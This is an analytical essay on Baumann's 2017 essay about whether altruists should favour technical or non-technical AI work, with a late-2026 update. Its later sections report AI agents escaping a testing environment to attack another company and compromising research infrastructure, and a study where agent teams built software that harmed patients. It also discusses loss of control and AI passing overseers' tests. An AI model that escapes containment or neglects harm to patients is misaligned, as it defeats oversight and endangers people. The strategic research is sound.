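# Tobias Baumann's "Strategic implications of AI scenarios"

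## What the essay asks and where it came from

In *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* (2017), Tobias Baumann asks how altruists who hope to influence artificial intelligence should spend their effort, given that they disagree about what advanced AI will look like. Some expect a single machine to overtake human intelligence abruptly, while others expect machine capabilities to spread through the economy over decades, as industrial technology did. Baumann relates these expectations to the choice between technical research on making AI safe and non-technical work on policy, international cooperation and values. In Baumann's view, technical research looks better the more central the problem of controlling AI is, the less of this research other people will do, and the easier it is to foresee how AI will develop. His own expectations, which he held without much confidence, left him "mildly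 sceptical" that technical work on control was the best way to shape AI. He also thought that effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of helping others, were somewhat neglecting non-technical work.

### Publication and author

Baumann first posted the essay on 28 June 2017 on his website *Cause Prioritization Research*, which he had started that spring to collect his thoughts on how best to reduce suffering. It is one of a run of seven posts. In May he had asked whether altruists should focus on AI at all, and a week after the essay he weighed the case for and against moral advocacy, one of the non-technical options. On 29 June he reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum and called it an "introductory exploration", though in the text he promises "a rigorous analysis". The first description fits better, since the essay is short and contains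 no formal model or probabilities.

Another copy appeared on the blog of the Foundational Research Institute, a small group founded in 2013 to study future suffering. The institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk in March 2020, partly because its staff had come to find the old name "confusing and grandiose" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). In the forum version, Baumann concludes that technical work is more promising if "others will invest sufficient resources" in it. The institute's copy has "will not invest" instead, and only that wording agrees with the reasoning before it.

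The institute's blog was new that June. Max Daniel wrote in the announcement, *Launching the FRI blog*, that researchers could post material there that no colleague had vetted, and that the blog would repost relevant research from current staff members' personal sites. The essay therefore presents Baumann's own view rather than an official position of the institute, and its appearance on the blog suggests that he was on staff by mid-2017. He had come to the subject recently. According to his *About me* page, he completed a master's in mathematics at Ulm University in 2016, along with a bachelor's in computer science and physics, and then worked as a quantitative trader at Jane Street Capital. He also did research at University College London on how artificial learners can cooperate better in social dilemmas.

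In 2020 Baumann and the writer Magnus Vinding founded the Center for Reducing Suffering, a research group focused on s-risks (EA Forum, *Center for Reducing Suffering*). In 2022 Baumann published *Avoiding the Worst*, a book on what s-risks are and how to reduce them.

### S-risks and Gloor's report

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far, including every war, famine and factory farm. The definition goes back to a 2016 essay by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, two researchers close to the institute. Baumann adopted it in an introductory FAQ that the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists under 2017. Daniel presented the idea at an effective altruism conference in Boston in June 2017, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, so Baumann's readers were only then becoming familiar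 with the term.

People who give these risks priority usually hold some form of suffering-focused ethics, a family of moral views on which preventing suffering has primary or particular importance. Most of these views are pluralistic, meaning they hold that other things matter too. They differ from other outlooks in how they judge catastrophes. Suppose a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than human experts in virtually every respect, killed all humans and filled space with machinery that felt nothing. Many people who worry about AI would count that among the worst possible results. For someone whose first concern is suffering, a future in which humans survive but vast numbers of other minds live in misery could be much worse.

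This was the starting point of Lukas Gloor (2016), in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a report for the institute that shows the debate Baumann entered a year later. Gloor observed that a utopian outcome requires a great deal to go right. The right people have to build the first dominant AI, they have to know which values to give it, they need a method for giving it those values, and they must guard against many failures that are hard to anticipate. If any of this goes wrong, the results could still differ enormously in how much suffering they contain. He sorted the bad results into three types:

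- Controlled AI with bad goals. The builders succeed completely in giving the AI the goals they want, but the goals are poor ones. For instance, they may care only about humans, so that their AI disregards the suffering of animals or artificial minds.
- Near misses. The builders understand the risks and almost succeed. Gloor imagined an AI with instructions to create as many human-like beings as possible under conditions meant to be good for them, where a programming mistake makes the conditions bad.
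- Uncontrolled AI. The AI has goals that nobody intended. It might run huge numbers of robot workers or scientific subprograms in pursuit of those goals, and if these can suffer, nothing in its goals would count against using them.

In Gloor's examples of uncontrolled AI, suffering comes from what the AI builds in pursuit of its goal, not from the goal itself. He inferred that an AI whose only goal is to protect a single paperclip might cause more suffering than one whose goal is to turn everything into paperclips. The first could spend almost all of its resources on defenses, simulations and research, while the second would have little room for side projects, because each one uses up material for paperclips. This inference is speculative and depends on artificial minds being able to suffer, but it shows why "uncontrolled" was too coarse a category for his purposes.

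Gloor concluded that some people should work on "fail-safe" measures, which reduce the suffering an AI causes if control over it fails. He suggested giving the AI a simpler, less ambitious backup goal that would take over if its main goal failed certain safety criteria. He also suggested directing safety research to whichever approach to building AI would have the worst consequences if control failed. His reasons were that avoiding a set of terrible outcomes should be easier than hitting one ideal outcome, that few people were working on this, and that hardly anyone's values would lead them to object. The first reason is plausible but unproven, and Gloor himself saw a difficulty with the backup goal, since people with different values would have to agree on the criteria that trigger it.

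Gloor also wrote a companion essay, *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* (2016), on why AI deserves this attention. He argued that a superintelligence would probably preserve its goals for far longer than any constitution or government lasts, and that it could spread across space, so influence over those goals would have larger and more lasting effects than influence over almost anything else. He thanked Baumann for comments on the text. He did not settle whether altruists should try to affect AI in a narrow, targeted way or through broader social change, and his 2019 revision still says that this needs further study.

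Baumann's essay addresses a question close to the one Gloor left open. Gloor had compared outcomes by how much suffering they might contain. Baumann instead compares kinds of work by how useful they would be under different AI scenarios, and he does not rank the scenarios by suffering. He discusses s-risks in one short passage, where he says that preventing them is his main interest and that this may lead to "slightly different strategic conclusions".

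### Five questions about AI and five kinds of work

Baumann begins with five questions that people commonly ask about the future of AI:

- When will humanity build general AI, if it ever does? A person's timeline is their estimate of how long this will take.
- Will the takeoff be hard or soft? Takeoff is the passage from human-level AI to superintelligence. It is hard, or fast, if abrupt and soft, or slow, if gradual. Gloor's companion essay gives a sense of the numbers: well under a year for a fast takeoff, several years or even decades for a slow one.
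- How closely will an AI's goals match human values?
- What architecture will advanced AI have? It might contain an explicit utility function, which is a formula that scores outcomes, or a module that supplies rewards. Its design might follow clean mathematical principles or consist of a messy collection of rules of thumb.
- Will advanced AI act as a single agent, or will superintelligence reside in a distributed system such as the economy?

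Much of the later argument depends on the last question. Agent-like AI is advanced AI that acts as a single unified agent. Baumann says the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, tends to assume this kind of AI in its models. With economy-like AI, advanced capabilities are spread over many systems and no single agent is in charge. Baumann explains in a footnote that one AI could run on computers all over the world and still act as a unit. He also concedes that it is unclear exactly what "acts like an agent" means. The distinction also affects his question about timing, because economy-like AI might have no single date of arrival.

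Other writers draw a similar contrast between "unipolar" and "multipolar" outcomes, though Baumann uses neither word. In a unipolar outcome there is a singleton, a single decision-maker with no serious rival. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and Gloor uses it for what an uncontrolled AI might become. "Unipolar" and "multipolar" describe how many powers there are, while "agent-like" and "economy-like" describe how advanced AI is organized. A world with five rival superintelligences, each a unified agent, would be multipolar but little like an economy of specialized systems. A world government could be a singleton without any superintelligence. Arguments about one contrast therefore do not automatically apply to the other.

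Baumann then lists five ways to work on the problem. People can study technical alignment, which is the task of making an AI's goals match human values. They can do other technical research, such as work on short-term problems whose solutions will still apply to more powerful systems, or on preventing the worst possible outcomes. They can do philosophical and conceptual work that raises awareness of the issues, or work on AI policy and strategy. Finally, they can try to improve the conditions around AI rather than working on AI directly, through better international cooperation or the spread of altruistic values.

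Five questions and five kinds of work make too many combinations for a short essay, so Baumann narrows the choice to one between technical and non-technical work. He also believes this choice makes the most difference to what people should do, though he does not argue for this belief. It has some practical appeal, since technical and non-technical work call for different training and careers, and someone choosing a degree faces roughly this decision.

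The simplification obscures some differences, though. Policy work and the spread of values are both non-technical, yet they can succeed or fail for different reasons. If humans are likely to lose control of AI, efforts to spread good values may be futile, as Baumann points out, while a policy that gives researchers more time could become more valuable. On the technical side, Baumann groups research on the worst outcomes with research on full alignment, although Gloor's case for fail-safe measures depends on the difference between them. Gloor's own choice between targeted and broad efforts also divides the work differently from Baumann's, because AI policy is non-technical but targeted. Baumann also mostly drops the question about architecture. He says that researchers need some idea of the design before they can start, but never says which designs would favor technical work.

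Baumann wants effective altruists to coordinate, with each person asking where additional effort would help most and what they are comparatively good at. He does not mean that everyone should make the same choice, and a movement that follows this advice might well pursue several approaches at once. He is comparing what the next researcher or donation would achieve in each area, so the comparison can favor non-technical work even if technical work is indispensable.

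### The three variables

Views about AI do not lead directly to a recommendation in Baumann's scheme. They pass through what he calls three intermediate variables:

1. Is the control problem of central importance? The control problem is how to make superintelligent AI act in accordance with human values.
2. How much technical safety work will other people do anyway, adjusted for its quality?
3. How certain can anyone be about the way AI will develop?

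Technical work is more valuable if the control problem is pivotal, if others will do too little about it, and if the picture of future AI is clear. The opposite conditions favor non-technical work. A disagreement about takeoff, for instance, matters to the choice only if it changes someone's judgment about one of these three conditions. This is the scheme's most useful feature, because it lets two people with different forecasts find out whether their disagreement affects which work to choose.

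The first two variables will often point the same way, because both depend on beliefs about timelines, takeoff and whether AI will be agent-like or economy-like. A person who expects agent-like AI after a hard takeoff will tend to think both that control is central and that too few people will have worked on it in time. But the same person may have no idea what design the AI will have. In that case, the first two variables favor technical research, while the third, certainty, counts against it. Baumann assigns no weights to the variables and gives no rule for such a case.

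## Whether controlling AI is the central problem

Baumann's first variable concerns the target of technical work. In the 2017 essay, he argues that such work is valuable if there are well-posed, tractable technical problems that must be solved for a good outcome. The control problem is the usual candidate, so the case for technical research depends partly on whether control will decide how AI turns out. It might not, because the technical side could prove easier than it looks, or the gravest dangers could come from poor security, rivals who fail to coordinate, or people who control their AI well but have selfish aims.

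### The case for putting control first

The case for treating control as the central problem rests mainly on two beliefs. The first is that AI will escape human control by default, or at least that this is fairly likely. If so, a technical solution would change the far future, while spreading better values might achieve nothing. The second is that takeoff will be hard. Baumann thinks that an abrupt takeoff and a loss of control tend to go together, and that humans might quickly be "out of the loop", with no time for policy or institutions to respond. He says very short timelines also favor technical work, mainly because they would leave safety research neglected.

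These beliefs support at most the claim that control is essential, which leaves open whether anyone can achieve it. A person might think uncontrolled AI is almost certain because they think the problem is hopeless, and would then expect little from one more researcher. The case for technical work is strongest where failure is likely without further research but avoidable with it. Baumann calls the work a "powerful lever" if uncontrolled AI is likely, which assumes that further research could prevent it.

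Baumann writes in a footnote that if control turns out to matter less, technical researchers could still work on security or on the subtopics that matter most for preventing the worst outcomes. A low score on this variable therefore weakens the case for research on control more than the case for technical research in general.

### AI without a single agent

If AI is like the economy, Baumann argues, the control problem "does not apply in its usual form", because there is no unified agent to control. Nobody can give an economy a goal the way a programmer might give one to a machine. He adds that gradual change would make AI's technical development harder to influence, just as people in the past arguably found industrialization difficult to steer.

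Baumann's comparison with industrialization does not by itself justify favoring non-technical work. An engineer in 1780 could not have designed the industrial economy of 1900. But because the change was slow, later generations had many chances to correct it, through technical work such as building safer boilers as well as non-technical work such as limiting factory hours. Industrialization suggests that designing far ahead is hard, but it would have been hard for a moral reformer in 1780 too. Baumann needs a reason why gradual change is harder for engineers to shape than for reformers. He argues that engineers need a more detailed picture of the future, but that reason belongs to his third variable.

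### The "event horizon" argument

Economy-like AI might not last. Many people argue that an agent-like superintelligence would eventually emerge from it, and Baumann finds this likely, though not certain. One might expect the prospect to restore the case for work on control. He thinks it does not, for reasons that can be set out in steps:

1. Whatever follows the first kind of advanced AI is hard to predict and hard to influence, so people today can mainly hope to shape that first kind directly.
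2. Suppose economy-like AI comes first and agent-like AI second.
3. The economy-like systems will by then surpass humans "by many orders of magnitude", and they will drive the development of what comes next.
4. Humans today therefore have almost no way to influence the agent-like AI directly through technical work.
5. They can still influence the economy-like AI, but it contains no single agent, so the usual control problem does not arise there.

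Baumann says the first transition may be an "event horizon", a term from physics for the boundary around a black hole. The comparison fits only half of his claim, because an observer outside a black hole cannot see past the horizon but can still throw things in. Similarly, people may be unable to predict what happens after the first transition but still be able to affect it.

Technical work could still shape AI beyond the supposed horizon through the first AI systems. If they design their successors, a great deal depends on whether they reliably do what humans want, and technical work can affect that. OpenAI argues similarly in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. Nobody knows how well this would work, since errors in the first systems might carry over into everything they build. Baumann's word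 "directly" leaves room for this kind of indirect influence. With that allowance, his argument is a reason to focus on making the first systems trustworthy rather than on designing a later superintelligence in advance, and it doesn't count against technical safety work as such.

The argument could also weaken the case for Baumann's alternatives. If minds far more capable than ours decide what comes next, altruistic values spread among humans can influence the second transition only through the first systems. A defender could answer that values carry over better than technical designs, because a concern for suffering stays relevant whatever the machines look like. That is plausible, but Baumann does not argue for it.

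A sharp horizon is also in tension with his own forecast of a soft takeoff, because it requires the first systems to be vastly superior to humans before any agent-like AI appears. In a soft takeoff, AI would spend years being slightly better than people at some things and worse at others, and people could still inspect and correct it. If agent-like AI emerged then, humans would have more influence over it than he allows. He gives no argument for the "many orders of magnitude".

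### Wei Dai's objection

Baumann returned to the subject at the end of 2018 in *Why I expect successful (narrow) alignment*. He argued that advanced AI would probably be narrowly aligned, meaning it would behave broadly as its human operators intend, whether or not their intentions are good. One of his reasons was that if AI emerges gradually or in a distributed way, people can more plausibly deal with safety problems as they arise, through testing and ordinary engineering.

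Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety and decision theory, replied on the Effective Altruism Forum on 2 January 2019 that this sentence conflates AI arriving gradually with AI being distributed across many systems. He accepted that a sufficiently gradual arrival would help, but noted that many people who expect a soft takeoff do not expect one that slow, and that such a slow arrival would also ease many other AI problems, including some that Baumann proposed working on instead. He argued that an economy of AIs would be harder to steer toward human values than one agent or a few. He suspected that distribution sounds safe only because people associate it with gradualness, and he suggested testing this by imagining AI rising equally fast in a single system and across many, then asking whether the second case really seems safer.

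In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, Magnus Vinding, who later co-founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Baumann, argues that even very rapid growth in AI need not be concentrated in one system, since a whole economy of machines could grow fast together. So all four combinations of speed and distribution are possible, and evidence for one property is not automatically evidence for the other.

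Baumann answered the same day. With many separate systems, he wrote, a local failure would not bring everything down at once, because the failing system could not gain a decisive advantage and take over the world. "So there'd be time to react." But he agreed that an economy-like scenario brings other safety problems, and that it might be very difficult to align the whole economy with human values. He no longer thought it safer overall, or at least not obviously so. (He added that from a suffering-focused perspective it might even be worse.)

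The reply makes a real point, but it holds only if failures are fairly independent and events move slowly enough for people to use the time. Failures would not be independent if most of the systems were copies of one model with the same flaw, and the second condition again assumes that change is gradual. Dai's diagnosis is therefore still largely right. The concession also matters for the 2017 essay, because if aligning a whole economy of AIs is important and very difficult, the control problem takes a different form without a single agent but is no less central.

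Dai also suggested that alignment research might be valuable partly because it would let people build unified agents safely and so prevent a less controllable AI economy. The essay's scheme doesn't account for this possibility. Baumann treats whether AI will be agent-like or economy-like as something to forecast, while on Dai's view technical work could help decide it.

### Tomasik's view and Baumann's forecast

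Baumann described his position as close to that of Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering. He leaned toward a soft takeoff, relatively long timelines and distributed, economy-like AI. He also questioned the notion of general superintelligence. He thought AI would probably overtake humans in one domain after another, so its rise would be gradual rather than explosive. He did not claim high confidence, since many experts disagreed.

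Tomasik's essay *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, begun in May 2014, gives the reasons that Baumann leaves out. Tomasik had once pictured a single machine racing ahead of everyone else, but a friend changed his mind by pointing out how severely computing power limits human-level minds. Tomasik also observed that nearly all past advances in AI had come in small steps, and that useful intermediate products would spread through society long before anyone completed a general AI. He was also impressed by the writer J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI trying to make itself a world power would have to outpace the entire human economy, and would do better to specialize and sell its services, as most people do.

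Tomasik discussed the idea of an intelligence explosion with two equations. Let *I* stand for the intelligence of AI systems. While humans do the engineering, intelligence rises at a constant rate, dI/dt = c. Once AIs improve themselves, it rises at a rate proportional to its current level, dI/dt = kI, which gives exponential growth. Tomasik pointed out that the constants matter. Suppose AI stands at 100 units and human engineers add 10 a year. If k is 0.02, the self-improving AI at first adds only 2 units a year and needs about 80 years to match the human engineers' pace. If k is 0.7, it starts by adding 70 units a year, seven times their pace. Growth is exponential in both cases, so knowing that it is exponential isn't enough to tell which one applies. Tomasik also doubted that the rate would stay proportional to intelligence, because the problems might get harder as the systems grew more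 complex.

Baumann gave more weight to the speed of digital minds. An AI that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person might do the work of 10,000 engineers, and people could copy it. The resulting change could look very abrupt to humans. But he expected many groups to have such systems by then, so no single project would have the advantage.

Two features of Tomasik's essay complicate Baumann's use of it. Tomasik defines a soft takeoff as one in which AI transforms society in a "distributed, continuous fashion", so a reader who adopts the term accepts both claims that Dai wanted to separate. He also thought that humans would eventually fall behind even in a soft takeoff, and that power would then pass to human minds running on computers, to "trusted AIs built from scratch", or to a combination of the two. In the long run, he found a singleton plausible. If people must eventually hand power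 to AIs that they trust, they need a way to make AIs trustworthy, though a soft takeoff may give them longer to find one.

Readers of the forum version of Baumann's essay questioned the forecast on other grounds. One commenter suggested in June 2017 that belief in a hard takeoff rests mostly on programming skill. AI might improve unevenly, but once it became superhuman at programming, it would soon become superhuman at everything else. The one exception the commenter saw was that programming might contain hidden difficulties, because writing good software for many fields requires understanding those fields. Another reader agreed, and thought that flexible programming across fields probably already requires general intelligence. A third argued that an AI would have to understand intelligence to improve it, just as the best programmer in the world cannot write a winning chess program without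 understanding chess. Because intelligence consists of many abilities, this reader expected several waves rather than a single takeoff.

### The forecast in late 2026

The expectation of long timelines has held up worst. Baumann gave no dates, but Tomasik put the chance of human-level AI within about 300 years at roughly 75 percent, barring major disasters. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

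The AI Futures Project's forecasts have changed quickly. Earlier in the year, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding, an easier milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. The November revision rests mainly on an estimate by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate from this that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. Under even their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of this was less than 4 percent. A surprise that large is a reason to distrust the next model too. METR's estimate is also uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

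Other evidence also suggests that timelines may be short. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Anyone choosing a career on the assumption of long timelines would now need a strong reason to keep that assumption.

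The speed of takeoff is still uncertain, though the evidence has moved against Baumann. In Tomasik's equations, a speed-up of 1.7 times would mean that AI already adds about 70 percent to what human engineers achieve, which is a substantial amount of the feedback Baumann doubted. This does not settle how fast the feedback will grow or how long it will take to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organizational change will determine how fast AI transforms society. If they are right, society might adapt gradually, as Tomasik imagined, even while AI itself takes off fast. Their argument therefore supports a soft takeoff in Tomasik's sense more than in Baumann's.

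Baumann's expectation that AI would gain skills domain by domain has held up well. OpenAI measured its agents' performance on research work in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). According to Udinmwen's news report on the findings, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify and open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. Kapoor's team plans to repeat the test as models improve.

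Baumann infers gradual progress from uneven progress, but this does not follow. AI needs to be good at AI research to accelerate its own development, but it does not need to master every domain. The 2017 commenter was right to single out programming as the skill to watch. The replies were also partly right, since AI did not gain every other ability at the same time as programming. Much now depends on whether AI also acquires the judgment to choose worthwhile research, which Lifland and colleagues call "research taste" and try to extrapolate.

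It is also unclear whether advanced AI will be distributed. Companies now run teams of AI agents, but one company can supply all the agents in a team and give them a common purpose, so a team can be more like a department than an economy. Such teams still allow a small test of Dai's worry that a system made of well-behaved parts may not behave well itself. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model.

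In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible because treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a perfect program that met the first goal would have cost over $1,400 per patient in the test group. The experiment therefore measured which goal the agents sacrificed. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the teams' programs was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had a gap of only 3 points, the smallest of the five models, so a small gap on one task did not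 mean there would be a small gap on the other.

Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, to notice that it harmed patients, or to fix it when they did notice. These behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap on the sepsis task but explained the news results less well. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most dependable remedy was having the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the whole system's safety.

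The study covers only Anthropic's models and cooperative teams, so it cannot show how an economy of competing AIs would behave, but it supports Dai's doubt that distribution by itself makes AI safer. The remedy also requires someone with the authority to appoint a safety lead. A company has that authority over its own agents, but nobody has it over a market of rivals. The experiment poses a clear technical problem, with measurable progress toward a solution, in a system with no single agent to control. Baumann thought economy-like AI would offer technical researchers few such problems.

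## How much others will do and how well AI can be foreseen

Baumann's second variable is how much technical safety work other people will do, adjusted for quality. Even if control is the central problem, altruists might do better to spend their time on something else if large companies will solve it anyway. His third variable is how well anyone can foresee the form that AI will take.

### When companies and governments join in

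Baumann expects a lot of outside help with AI safety if timelines are long, takeoff is soft, or AI is like the economy. The field might then attract "large amounts of money and skilled time", on a scale he compares to mainstream concern about climate change. As AI spreads through industry, its failures will become dangerous or costly, so customers or regulators will force companies to make it safe. There could also be an "AI Sputnik moment", a shock like the Soviet satellite launch of 1957, which led the United States to spend heavily on science and space. Effective altruists have few resources compared with governments and large companies, so their technical work would add little in such a world. Baumann suggests that AI policy, or spreading altruistic values among AI researchers, might then be more promising.

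Short timelines have the opposite effect. Baumann lists them under the control problem, but his reason is that safety research would be more neglected, which belongs under the second variable. This matters a little because a reader who follows the essay's layout could count short timelines twice, as a sign that control is central and as a sign that few people are working on it.

By the same reasoning, the essay's summary needs the word "not", which appears in the copy kept by the Center on Long-Term Risk but is missing from the forum copy. Baumann argues that heavy investment by others "reduces the value of technical AI safety work", so he would contradict himself without the word.

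He allows two exceptions. Some questions, such as how to prevent s-risks, may stay neglected however much funding there is. Safety techniques might also stop working once AI passes some level of capability, in which case the industry's work on ordinary products would not help with superintelligence. Baumann says it is unclear how far this is true. *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* is more hopeful, arguing that lessons from current models are relevant to more powerful ones. The opposing worry is that a system able to outthink its overseers might pass every test they can devise.

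In 2018 Baumann made the prediction more strongly. He expected "huge amounts of resources" to go into alignment if the problem became apparent and serious, since a powerful system that doesn't reliably do what its owner wants is not economically useful. This was one of his reasons for putting the chance of successful narrow alignment at about 90 percent, or 80 percent after allowing for thoughtful people who disagreed. He had earlier drawn a comparison with climate change, which gets plenty of attention but remains unsolved. He replied to this difficulty that climate change is mostly a coordination problem, while narrow alignment is an engineering problem that nobody has an interest in keeping unsolved. This distinction is fair but incomplete, because rival companies may each have an interest in spending less on safety than they would if everyone else spent more, which is also a coordination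 problem.

Wei Dai questioned the economic argument in comments from January 2019, arguing that a company can profit for years from an AI that shares none of its values and behaves well only because of rewards and punishments. Baumann replied that if the owner cares only about short-term gain, this is a problem of cooperation rather than a failure of narrow alignment. An owner who cares about the long term would prefer a properly aligned system if she could tell the difference, which he admitted was "a fairly strong assumption". Relying on that assumption weakens the prediction considerably. Customers can only insist on qualities they can check, so market pressure may produce a lot of safety work that amounts to little after adjusting for quality.

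### Who should do the work, and when

Baumann adds that later researchers may be better at the job. If people enhance human intelligence before they build advanced AI, the enhanced minds will probably work on safety too. His examples are emulations, which are minds copied from brains onto computers, and iterated embryo selection, which means selecting embryos for intelligence over several generations in a laboratory. Even without such technology, later researchers will have a closer view of the problem. He also regards blogs and online forums as a weak form of intelligence enhancement that already helps people exchange ideas.

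Baumann says this argument is less relevant if AI may arrive soon, but that qualification now looks too strong. His 2018 essay mentions another kind of helper, AI systems slightly less powerful than the ones people need to align. These would appear shortly before advanced AI whether it comes in 2027 or 2100, so they could make later safety work more productive even on short timelines, if people can trust their output.

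Dai also objected that Baumann had assumed alignment research to be highly parallelizable, meaning that many people can do it at the same time. If a solution took ten two-year steps, for example, each building on the last, a thousand researchers who arrived five years before superintelligence would finish only two of them, whatever their budget. Early work would then be worth more than its share of the total, because it would bring the whole schedule forward.

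Baumann thought alignment work was "fairly parallelizable", and that later researchers would have a potentially very large advantage because they would know what AI techniques looked like. He asked whether there was any precedent for a technology whose safety work was so serial that people had to start long in advance. Nobody in the discussion offered one, but that is only weak evidence, because people have usually been able to make a technology safe after seeing it fail, and the dispute is about a case where that might not be possible. If the forecasts of short timelines are right, the objection that some of the work is serial is also stronger now than in 2019, because less time remains to do that work in order.

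### Betting on the neglected scenario

Baumann thinks a soft takeoff is likely and that others will then do plenty of safety work, so he looks for ways to help outside technical research. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord had started from much the same premise and reached a different conclusion in *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff* (2014), a note for the Global Priorities Project, a research group in the effective altruism movement. Like Baumann, they compared the public support a slow takeoff might bring with support for work on climate change, and they guessed that it could lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. They accepted that working serially has some benefits, but expected the quantity of extra work to outweigh them.

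A fast takeoff would bring no such help, so an additional researcher would make the most difference there. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that safety research should generally focus on this scenario. They called this a hedge, since they thought a slow takeoff would probably turn out better.

They confined the advice to technical research. They thought it a mistake to assume a fast takeoff in broader strategy, because people's decisions can affect its speed, and they wanted altruists to push for a slow one. Baumann treats the speed of takeoff, like the form of AI, only as something to predict, although non-technical work could be valuable because it slowed takeoff.

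The case for technical work also depends on how hard the problem is. If a fast takeoff leaves too little time for any realistic effort to succeed, extra research achieves nothing. When a reader raised this in 2017, the reply was that it called for only a modest adjustment, since no argument about the problem's difficulty seemed very robust. The reply also said that if progress depends on the logarithm of the work done, extra effort may matter most where there is least of it. For example, if each tenfold increase in the number of researchers brings the same gain in safety, going from 10 researchers to 100 helps as much as going from 100 to 1,000, so each person added to the smaller field contributes about ten times as much.

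Vinding objected in 2022 to the "rather quick step" from the premise that AI will dominate the future to a focus on technical work for fast takeoff. He thought people too often took this focus for granted, though he didn't call it unreasonable. A slow transition could also lock in the values that govern the future for a very long time, so the stakes may be just as high. Altruists may be more likely to succeed, and to avoid accidental harm, when change is slow. To influence the single system that ends up in power, they would first have to guess which system that will be. If power is widely distributed, laws, institutions and shared values could still affect the behavior of many agents at once.

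Most of this is about how much is at stake, while Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument is about neglect, so both sides could be partly right. Slow scenarios could matter as much as fast ones even if an extra researcher makes more difference in the fast ones. But Vinding's point about the chance of success bears directly on Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument, because work on a neglected problem is valuable only if it might help.

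Some simple numbers, which are illustrative and not Baumann's, show how much depends on this. Suppose that the next unit of each kind of work has the following value:

| | Soft takeoff | Hard takeoff | Expected value if hard takeoff has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical work | 1 | 10 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 |
| Non-technical work | 2 | 1 | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 |

In this example, technical work has the higher expected value, even though a soft takeoff is four times as likely as a hard one and non-technical work is twice as valuable in a soft takeoff. If *p* is the probability of a hard takeoff, the expected value is 1 + 9*p* for technical work and 2 − *p* for non-technical work. Technical work is therefore better whenever *p* is above 10 percent, and here it is 20 percent. So someone can agree with Baumann that takeoff will probably be soft and still reasonably choose technical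 work.

The result is sensitive to the value of 10 for technical work in a hard takeoff, which Vinding's doubts would reduce. If that value were only 5, the two options would be equal at a probability of 20 percent, and if it were 3, at one third. Baumann needs an estimate like this to get from his forecast to a recommendation, and he doesn't give one.

### Outside investment by late 2026

The number of people working on AI safety has grown but is still small. Longterm Wiki, which compiles others' estimates, lists about 1,100 full-time workers in 2025, 600 of them technical and 500 non-technical, with annual growth since 2020 of 21 percent for technical work and 30 percent for non-technical work. These figures are rough and easily miss people who do safety research at universities or at companies that don't describe themselves as safety organizations. The wiki also estimates philanthropic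 funding in 2024 at $110 million to $130 million, a tiny fraction of what the world spends on climate change. Philanthropic funding is a poor test of Baumann's prediction, though, because he was predicting what companies and governments would spend.

Companies' behavior is better evidence. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Fortune, 2026). This is the closest event so far to the Sputnik moment Baumann imagined. That August, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the attack and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in its coming model Astra had "added urgency" to its work on monitoring, alignment and containment.

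OpenAI also accepted some delay. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its newest deployment models for two weeks after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. On 7 August it moved Astra to more secure computers. Over the following week, the computing power it assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 percent and that for other classes rose by 17.2 percent, so much of the effort moved to other models. By early September OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

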